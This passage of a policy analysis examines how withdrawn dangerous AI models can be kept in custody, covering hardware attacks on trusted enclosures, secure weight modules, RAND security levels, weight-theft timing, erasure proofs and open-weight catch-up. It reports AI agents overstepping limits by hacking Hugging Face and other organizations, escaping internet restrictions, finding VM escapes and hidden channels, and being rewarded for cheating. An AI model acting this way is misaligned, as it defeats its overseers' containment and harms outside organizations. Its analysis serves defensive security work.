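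Sakurai describes two attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which use a device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. The attacks work because current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. On some Intel systems, an attacker can obtain the signing key this way. A proper fix requires new hardware, and as of 2026 Sakurai thinks waiting for one is unrealistic.

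Sakurai's alternative is to check who manages the machine. An organization with a well-guarded data center would sign a certificate for each of its chips, and a broker would release keys only to chips on the organization's list. This should stop an outsider from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data center. Sakurai, who works for a confidential computing company, built a prototype that added about five milliseconds to verification.

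But the method assumes that the organization's own staff won't attack the machines. That is reasonable when a bank rents servers from a cloud company, but much less so when a developer has reluctantly locked a dangerous model that will run in the developer's own data center. The developer would have a motive to copy the weights and plenty of time alone with the hardware. The machines should therefore be somewhere that none of the parties can enter alone.

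Guarding the building may not be enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the signing key on one generation of AMD server processors. Storing keys in a separate, simpler component would reduce such risks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that small cryptographic modules tend to have fewer hidden flaws than a main processor, but they still need protection against physical tampering.

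### Secure weight modules

A more ambitious approach is to build a machine that can run a model but has no function for exporting it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside. It would have no operating system or other general-purpose software. Users could send requests and receive answers through a very limited interface, but couldn't install programs or read the memory.

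The main advantage of a simpler device is that it would have much less to attack. Even the best systems built on trusted execution environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. A simpler device would also be easier to verify mathematically.

Companies already use hardware security modules, sealed devices that protect cryptographic keys, but these contain fairly simple chips, while a secure weight module would need something close to a full AI processor. Gekker and colleagues propose a module with a memory area that accepts the weights once and a separate area for inputs and outputs, with fixed connections between them that can't carry weights out. They suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%.

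The casing would also have to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The current US standard for cryptographic modules wasn't written to address such attacks. Leading firms estimate that developing this level of tamper resistance would take 18 months to four years. The complete module is only a proposal, and Gekker and colleagues think it is probably several years from production.

Even a perfect module would have to release the model's answers, which are all that distillation requires. Designers could return less information with each answer, add random noise or watch for suspicious patterns of requests, but nobody has yet solved this problem for many uses of AI. The problem matters less for a withdrawn model that a few researchers question under supervision than for a product with millions of users.

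### Locking a model during training

The methods above protect weights that already exist in readable form. Model locking would encrypt weights from the beginning. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a secure processor that would control everything entering or leaving each AI chip and encrypt any piece of the model on its way out. Several parties could jointly hold the key needed to deploy the model, so the three-of-five arrangement could be in place before training begins.

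One possible basis for dividing control is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing an AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Rival countries would find it hard to trust a jointly controlled key if one of them had secretly designed the hardware, so they would need some assurance that the manufacturer hadn't installed a back door. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that an international body or the countries themselves oversee production. In this demanding process, the overseers would send monitoring processors to randomly chosen test centers and examine detailed images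 of the chips to check that they match the agreed design.

Model locking is still a proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites an estimate that it needs one to five more years of research. The paper also warns that a lock wouldn't prevent the developer from misusing the model internally. A company with permission to test a locked model could use it to write code or plan a cyberattack without removing the weights.

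Researchers also use "model locking" for techniques that alter the model itself so that it works badly without a key. In *LLA* (2025), a key in the AI chip controls how the model shuffles numbers between two stages of its calculations. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) uses a small block of neurons as the key, and without it the model's accuracy falls almost to guessing. Both are research designs for preventing unauthorized use. They seem less suitable than encryption for a very dangerous model, because a thief would have most of the weights in readable form and could try to repair the rest.

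### What technical locks can enforce

If the hardware works, the holders can decide who runs a model, on which machines and until when. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that knowing where a model is running becomes much easier when only particular chips can decrypt it. The holders can keep those chips in one guarded building and refuse a key to every other machine.

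A time limit requires a clock that the operator can't turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires the monitoring processor to have a reliable clock, and the Weight Custody Manifest also depends on a suitable time source. Siddique cautions that software recording a permission as expired doesn't prove that the machine has wiped the key from its memory. Still, expiring permission is a good default for a dangerous model, because the model stops if the holders can't agree on whether to renew the permission.

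These controls apply to machines and organizations, but they do much less to limit what an authorized person does with the model. A scientist developing a vaccine and one planning an attack could send requests to the same approved software and get equally useful answers. The holders could approve only software that filters requests and keeps logs, and attestation would show that it had these safeguards. But attestation wouldn't show whether the filters could catch a disguised request, and somebody would still need permission to read the logs. A system that hides every request from the model's provider, as Cohere's service is meant to, would make this supervision harder.

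Encryption also doesn't protect copies made before the model was encrypted, such as an earlier checkpoint on another server. Training on chips that encrypt everything from the start would largely prevent unencrypted copies, but such chips aren't available yet.

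## Whether a withdrawn model can be kept secure

The risk of keeping a withdrawn model depends largely on whether anyone still runs it. A file in cold storage can't act, so the danger is that someone steals it, either by breaking in or by abusing existing access. A model that researchers run can also act on its own, so they have to contain it as well as guard it. People arguing about deletion often confuse theft with containment, although the evidence on the two is quite different.

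### Five levels of protection against theft

The best-known scale for protection against theft comes from RAND, a US research organization. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels, each based on which attackers a developer could probably stop. The last column gives the rough resources they assume for each kind of attack.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources behind the attack |
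|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

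A developer at RAND's security level 3 should withstand a gang that spends months on a break-in, but probably could not withstand an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service. This level is separate from Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, but both are meant to stop broadly similar attackers.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, sets out 262 controls, or individual security requirements, adapted from a catalog by the US standards agency NIST. The controls are meant to stop organized criminals and insiders, and they address 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. A developer could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. That is too slow for a company that has just discovered that a model is dangerous, unless it can move the weights somewhere safer in the meantime.

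Protection against states takes much longer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, because developers have to plan these years ahead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes a similar level of protection for the research ideas behind a model, which could involve isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on employees' travel and remote work. Some of these measures might need government help. But RAND considers weights easier to protect than ideas, which are spread across many people and documents.

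Gekker and colleagues also conclude that no company can deal with state attackers on its own. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority in AI security. Hardware that protects weights while a model runs came fourth, and a tamper-proof weight module came eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in more security spending, but not an obvious one in putting deterrence first.

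### How close developers are

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't confirm them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying that neither was "even fully at" level 3.

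Anthropic's own account is better evidence. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the required level. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has little reason to invent such a weakness, though it does have a reason to say that its competitors share it.

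Developers' published safety policies are less useful for judging their security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may do more or less than its policy promises.

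Insiders are a particular concern for a withdrawn model, since a guard or engineer can bypass many of the defenses that stop a hacker. In October 2026 US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven and concerns eavesdropping, not the theft of weights. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had long complained that foreign governments could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders and states. One source told the newspaper that an OpenAI executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. AI labs are also hiring from US intelligence to counter state espionage, according to Constantin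 (2026).

Better security slows ordinary AI work. Rosen says developers would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give fewer employees access, which could delay new models. Slower work matters little for a withdrawn model, because nobody needs to improve it or serve it to customers. A company at level 3 could therefore probably protect one stored model much better than the models its staff use every day. No public test has shown whether that protection would stop a determined state.

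### How long a thief needs to copy a model

The size of a large model gives defenders some time. A thief could copy a two-terabyte file in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, but would need about 18 days at 10 megabits a second.

This is why developers limit the outgoing bandwidth of the systems that hold their weights. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. A limit needn't interfere much with normal service, because answers to customers are mostly text and are much smaller than the weights. The limit is less effective if the thief can shrink the model first. The half-terabyte quantized version would take under five days to copy out at the slower speed.

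The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft and stops it. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models regained unauthorized internet access on July 8, and a security alert led staff to investigate on July 19. In those 11 days, a thief limited to 10 megabits a second could have copied about 60% of the two-terabyte file.

Cold storage removes the outgoing connection, so a thief has to reach the disk or persuade someone else to. Copying two terabytes to a fast portable drive at one gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes, so an employee who is alone with a readable copy for an hour has enough time. This is another reason to encrypt the weights and store the key elsewhere.

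### The containment failures of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented of the year's containment failures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running on this model executed code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

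OpenAI traced the incident partly to the model's training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or getting around technical restrictions. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The company also hadn't applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize how serious it was.

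OpenAI responded by quarantining the research model's weights and tightening access to weights generally. The quarantine is a rare public example of a developer placing a model's weights in stricter custody because of what the model did. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI doesn't explain who can still access the weights or what would end the quarantine.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Harmful software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Misconfiguration is a more ordinary cause than a model finding several unknown flaws, and probably easier to fix, but it can happen to any custodian that runs a model, however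 good its equipment. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic has since begun restricting internet access for its newest models.

OpenAI had another failure on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to identify the writer of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that after one successful trial the agent sent 18 more questions. The monitors detected this, and the training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

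The September incident did far less harm than the Hugging Face break-in, but it was in some ways more worrying because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its defenses. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) describes those upgrades as insufficient. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case for the run that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The company decided not to resume training the model, even though the training process had correctly penalized the behavior.

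### OpenAI's rebuilt sandboxes

OpenAI no longer gives its models in training access to the live internet. They now practice browsing and using applications in an "offline world" made from saved web pages. OpenAI says that sandboxes restrict what each model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and further controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

To test these barriers, OpenAI had teams of agents look for weaknesses, using its models with the strongest hacking skills and a large amount of computing power. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the company's monitors, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and hidden channels through which agents could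 communicate.

Some connections had stayed open for purposes such as logging and checking users' identities. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. OpenAI fixed flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1. It has made this kind of testing part of its safety cases and reserved computing power to continue it.

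The results suggest that the rebuilt system is considerably better than the one that failed in July. They also show how many weaknesses remained after the first round of repairs. The tests can't show that a more capable future model would find no weaknesses, and OpenAI concludes that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

An air gap, or complete physical separation from the internet, would be stronger but expensive for a working developer. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that research teams would have to move to data centers around the world. He doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. His objection applies much less to a single withdrawn model, which a few researchers could visit in one building.

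### Whether the failures support deletion

People who favor deletion infer from the incidents that nobody can be trusted to contain a dangerous model. OpenAI and Anthropic have more money and expertise than almost any other possible custodian, and they still failed several times in one year. This is a strong argument against running a dangerous model with tools that let it write and execute code, but a much weaker one for deleting a model that nobody runs.

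All these failures involved running models with tools, as people who would keep the weights point out, and a disk in a safe can't search for gaps in a network. But OpenAI's agents gained control of part of the company's own infrastructure, which is a strong reason to keep a withdrawn model's weights off any connected system. The missed warning in May is also relevant, because a vault too depends on staff recognizing that a small irregularity is serious and telling someone who can act.

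The evidence on theft supports deletion much more strongly. If the leading developers can't reliably keep out state hackers, a developer that keeps a model a state badly wants risks having it stolen. A 1% annual risk of theft adds up to about 26% over thirty years, and a 0.1% annual risk adds up to about 3%. Nobody knows the real figure for an encrypted disk in a guarded vault, and it may be very low. Even so, keeping a model for decades requires much better security than studying it for six months and then deleting it.

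Research can be fairly safe if scientists only question the model on an isolated machine and give it no tools. They would still have to guard against a dangerous answer leaving the room, or the model persuading someone to help it. But some of the most valuable research would need tools. To find out why OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, for example, researchers would probably have to give it a similar task and let it run code. They would then need most of the protections that OpenAI has built since July, and the risk of escape would be much higher than if they only asked it questions.

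### Whether another holder would be safer

The risk of theft after a transfer depends heavily on whether the developer gives up its own copies. As a rough example, suppose the developer's copy has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, and a new custodian's copy would have a 0.5% chance. If the developer deletes its copy after the transfer, the annual risk falls to 0.5%. If it keeps the copy, and the two risks are independent, the annual risk rises to about 2.5%. The handover also creates another opportunity for theft.

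A national laboratory may well be better protected than a company, but governments can also share their expertise with developers. Rosen wants governments to give developers classified threat assessments and help from security specialists. Gekker and colleagues propose better vetting of employees with access to sensitive AI systems. With this help, a developer could better guard an offline copy without giving the state a chance to use the model.

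Another holder may be worse at containing a model that is still running. OpenAI reports that during a hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions involving outside services. The institute thought it might have contributed to this by not explicitly telling the agents how they could use the internet. A commercial escrow firm has far less experience of testing advanced models than the institute, so it would probably find containment even harder.

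Moving a model is therefore easiest to justify when nobody intends to run it. If researchers still need to run it with tools, it is probably safer to leave it, under outside supervision, with a developer that has working containment until another holder has built and tested comparable containment.

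## Whether other copies and equivalent models defeat custody

Even perfect custody of a dangerous model may not protect anyone if someone has kept another copy or another developer has built a model that can do the same things. Better record-keeping and inspections make a hidden copy less likely, but they don't reduce the risk from another developer's model.

### Proving that someone has a file

A cryptographic proof can show that someone has a file without anyone else receiving it. In 2007 Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski introduced the proof of retrievability, which lets customers check that a storage company hasn't lost their data. Supporters of preserving old AI models want developers to use similar proofs to show that they have kept the models.

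For a two-terabyte model, the developer could divide the file into about 500 million blocks of four kilobytes and calculate a hash of each block, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until only one is left. The developer registers that last hash publicly as the model's fingerprint. Later, a verifier asks the holder for some randomly chosen blocks. For each one, the holder returns the block and the 29 intermediate hashes that link it to the fingerprint, about five kilobytes in all. The verifier uses them to recalculate the last hash, which should match the registered fingerprint.

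The verifier doesn't need many blocks. If 1% of the file is missing, 460 random requests have a 99% chance of hitting a missing block, and the answers take up just over two megabytes. The developer also adds error-correcting data before storing the file, so it can rebuild the model if the missing part is too small for the checks to detect. This simple version reveals the requested blocks, but more elaborate versions hide them by returning only a short result computed from them. An escrow agent could answer the same requests about an encrypted file without having the key.

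Correct answers show that the holder can access the registered file, but a developer could have registered a file of zeros, so an auditor still has to test the original to confirm that it is the model. The answers are also the same however many copies exist, and a custodian that had lost its deposit could answer from a copy kept elsewhere.

### Proving that a device is empty

A proof of secure erasure works by filling a device's memory. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed it in 2010 for small devices such as sensors. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold, then a fresh random number, and asks for a hash of both. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that had kept a model's weights wouldn't have room for all of it and couldn't compute the right hash. The number comes last so that the device can't compute the hash as the data arrives and discard the data.

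Filling a four-terabyte drive with random data at one gigabyte a second takes a little over an hour. The verifier has to know the drive's true capacity, including the spare cells in a solid-state drive, and has to disconnect it from other machines that could store the data for it. Shredding an ordinary drive in front of witnesses is simpler and more convincing. The proof makes more sense for expensive AI chips that the developer wants to keep using.

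Passing the erasure test shows only that one device no longer holds the weights. Suppose an engineer copies a model onto a portable drive and takes it home. The escrow agent then proves that it has the deposit, and every machine on the developer's list passes the erasure test. Both results are correct, but the engineer still has the drive, and no cryptographic test can find a device that nobody has presented for testing.

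### Looking for undeclared copies

The developer can make hidden copies less likely by limiting where readable weights exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data center and monitoring it closely. An investigator who later has to account for every copy could then search two or three buildings instead of dozens.

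The developer also needs an inventory in which staff register a fingerprint for every checkpoint, backup and modified version when they create it. Outside auditors can then compare the inventory with storage records, network logs and cloud bills. This is a good way to find forgotten copies, because an old backup usually leaves a trace in some other record, but it is much less likely to uncover a copy that someone deliberately kept out of the records.

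Whistleblowers are more useful against deliberate concealment. *Mechanisms to Verify* rates whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective, and they need no new technology. A company that secretly keeps a model for its engineers has to trust all of them to stay quiet, while a thief working alone has no accomplices who could report the theft.

Verification is harder between countries because a government can use its intelligence services to hide a copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. It recommends tracking AI chips, which come from a narrow supply chain, rather than relying on detecting secret data centers. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. Future chips might report their location by measuring how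 quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world, though anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report.

Countries could also keep records of what their chips do. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, then estimate whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a violation. Most of the technical methods need years of development, but physical access can often substitute for them if governments allow it.

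Much of this accounting is meant to catch large training runs, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and a half-terabyte quantized version would fit in seven, not counting working memory. One of the more promising methods limits how much data can leave a group of, for example, 128 chips, so that the group can't join a large training run. It is designed to leave enough capacity to run a model, so it wouldn't stop anyone from using a hidden copy.

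Chip monitoring might reveal a country that runs a hidden model on a large scale, but probably not one that only asks it a few hundred questions about a pathogen.

### Which derivatives count as the same model

An inventory needs a rule for which files count as the withdrawn model. If only exact copies count, the developer can keep a slightly fine-tuned version. If everything the model influenced counts, the rule could cover most of the developer's later work, since engineers use existing models to write code and prepare training data for new ones.

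A more workable rule would cover any derivative that has the dangerous ability or in which a skilled team could cheaply restore it.

A distilled model learns from whichever of the original's answers its developer collected. One trained on customer service conversations is probably harmless, but one trained on thousands of hacking sessions may have much of the original's hacking skill. Testers should try fine-tuning the model before they clear it, because a model that does poorly at first may need only a little more training to show the ability.

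Outsiders may have distilled the model too. ITmedia's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026), a Japanese report on open-weight models, says the White House stepped up accusations of improper distillation by Chinese companies in July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. These are only allegations, but a model that has answered millions of questions may already have passed on some of its abilities to models its developer doesn't control.

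A late checkpoint should count as a copy unless tests show that it lacks the dangerous ability. An early one may be harmless as it stands, but it still reduces the computation needed to rebuild the model. A checkpoint from halfway through training could save roughly half of that computation.

Whether a base model should count as equivalent to the finished model depends on why the developer withdrew the finished one. If the finished model contained too much knowledge about pathogens, the base model almost certainly does too, and nobody has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. If the finished model was deceptive, the base model may not need to count as equivalent, and the developer could reuse it, as OpenAI planned to do after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

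No rule can recall derivatives or copies that are already public. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. It was eventually withdrawn but still circulates widely.

### How soon equivalent models appear

When the US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, several security specialists thought it was only delaying the inevitable spread of similar abilities. In *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, a WIRED article from that month, Tarah Wheeler of the consulting firm TPO Group suggested that Anthropic's competitors might already have similar models and be holding them back. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard and the University of Toronto, expected other models to catch up within months and open-source models to take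 slightly longer. He also thought that smaller models could already match much of the restricted models' performance with more sophisticated prompting. Anthropic largely agreed about the trend. In April, Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous abilities, had urged people to prepare for such abilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months".

Open-weight equivalents matter most because nobody can withdraw them. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached on Epoch's hacking index six to seven months earlier.

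The lag may be shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3 he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

These figures depend heavily on the test. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Kimi K3 took first place from Fable 5 on a popular coding leaderboard within a day of its release, only about five weeks after Fable 5 came out. But ITmedia reports that Kimi K3 ranked only tenth on an index of more practical tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. An old test can hide a gap when all the leading models now get nearly everything right.

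The bigger problem for custody is that the figures describe the average progress of models that outsiders can test. A developer that withdraws a model before release may be further ahead than the figures indicate, especially if the model is unusually good at one dangerous task. But an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, not the best one. No general index measures when a public model can first do the particular harm, which is the date that matters.

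Models with equivalent capabilities can also behave differently. If a developer withdrew its model for deceiving users, the withdrawal would still serve a purpose even if a rival had an equally capable model that didn't tend to deceive them.

### What a few months are worth

A delay of four to seven months is valuable if people use it to reduce the harm the next such model could do. The developer of a hacking model can give trusted defenders access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so they can fix software before attackers have a similar tool. As a rough example, if defenders fixed 5% of the remaining flaws every week, about 41% would be left after four months and about 21%, roughly half as many, after seven. Real progress would be less even because some organizations never install updates, and an attacker may need only one flaw.

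Cold storage would waste much of this time, since nobody could use the model to search for flaws. The months are more useful if the model stays in restricted operation, or if the developer gives software companies a list of the flaws already found before it stores the model.

A delay is less useful against a model that helps design pathogens. Governments can't develop new vaccines or build factories for them as quickly as a company can issue a software update. Fewer people can cause a pandemic during the several months of delay, but the world may be hardly better prepared when an equivalent model arrives. People would be protected for longer only if the developers of equivalent models held them back as well.

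If every developer assumes that someone else will publish an equivalent model, nobody has much reason to hold back, and the prediction comes true. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI may well have been right about its model's added risk, but each release makes the next one easier to justify.

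### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek adopted rules in December 2026 that could lengthen the delay. A summary of the company's policy on systemic risks is titled *DeepSeek AI 系统性风险管理政策摘要*, according to *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model can fall into a different level in each area.

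| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the relevant safety evaluations |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Comparison with the company's red lines, strict safeguards and committee approval, with staged release as an option |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, as well as committee approval |

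Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters used on the company's own service, because those filters don't come with the weights. It assesses its own service separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that approval to offer a model through the website or API doesn't authorize publishing its weights. If the company can't show a sufficient safety margin, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

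An ethics committee of at least seven people will make these decisions. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that its members come from DeepSeek's management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. She doubts that companies will always follow rules they set for themselves when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek hasn't yet withheld any model under the policy.

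DeepSeek also defines the levels by comparison with other models, which is a weakness. If a competitor publishes a model that is dangerously good at hacking, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model falls into L1 and avoids the analysis required at higher levels. The ordinary evaluations might still stop it, but fixed limits on what a published model may do would be safer.

DeepSeek also can't lengthen the delay by itself. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot released the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro and that Mistral released those for Large 4 that week. China's government could require all Chinese developers to be more cautious. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that observers have speculated about this since January 2025, yet open releases have continued. The day after Kimi K3 came out, President Xi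 Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source.

Commercial interests may have more effect. ITmedia reports that the time between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, and that developers increasingly delay for business reasons rather than for safety reviews.

### Export controls on open weights

Export controls can do little about weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they work only at the right chokepoints. US export rules generally don't cover published information, so the government would normally have to issue an order before publication. A January 2025 US rule, which the Commerce Department abandoned that May, would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The United States also has little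 power to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model in China.

A government has more power over the services that people use to find and run models than over copies already shared. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment and enforcing the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights globally within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child pornography, even though some criminals still get them, and that a banned model would be much harder to find. He accepts that US law can't easily reach foreign data centers, so he wants the US to cooperate with China.

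The size of the leading open models supports MacCarthy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at two bytes each would fill 5.6 terabytes and need about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals have such a system, and cloud companies could refuse to run the model for them. But quantizing the weights to four bits would reduce this to about 18 chips, which an organized group could buy or rent abroad. A ban could therefore delay small groups, but it would do little against a foreign state, and it would become less effective as smaller models improved.

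A review before publication would have a better chance, and MacCarthy gives an example of a model that might need one. During a hacking test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. If reviewers found that it behaved the same way, they could stop it only before the weights were published. But the voluntary review in the United States reportedly exempts open models, and the industry has lobbied hard against restrictions on them. ITmedia reports that 235 companies had signed July's open letter by the end of its first week.

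### Whether withdrawal disarms defenders

Opponents of withdrawal argue that it does harm even during the months it gains, because defenders lose the model while attackers use a different one. Chris Wysopal, a cofounder of the security company Veracode, says in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* that the question is whether a restriction meaningfully reduces risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer". Hugging Face's experience supports him. When closed models blocked its investigation of the break-in, the company used GLM instead, according to ITmedia. A model from the same Chinese developer now leads the open models on Epoch's hacking index.

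This argument is strongest when the withdrawn model is only slightly better than public ones. Anthropic's tests of the disputed jailbreak suggested this was true of Fable 5, at least for the flaws in the demonstration. If a model is far ahead of public ones, attackers have no comparable substitute, and withdrawing it from general use may protect far more people than it inconveniences.

Defenders also don't need the model to be public. Verified access to the closed models would have solved Hugging Face's problem. But they need access quickly. In June, the approved American companies waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back, which is too long for a company whose systems are under attack. While a hacking model is still on sale, a developer that may have to withdraw it should therefore verify the organizations that will need it in an emergency.

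## When and by whom a model should be moved between tiers

In 2026 companies and officials mostly improvised the rules for withdrawing a model. OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to bring a model back, and the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June without publishing a standard for lifting the restriction. Biological laboratories and nuclear sites have for decades followed rules that require stricter controls for more dangerous material. Some of these rules also cover moving the material, destroying it, and cases where an earlier safety assessment turns out to be wrong.

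### Graded rules for germs

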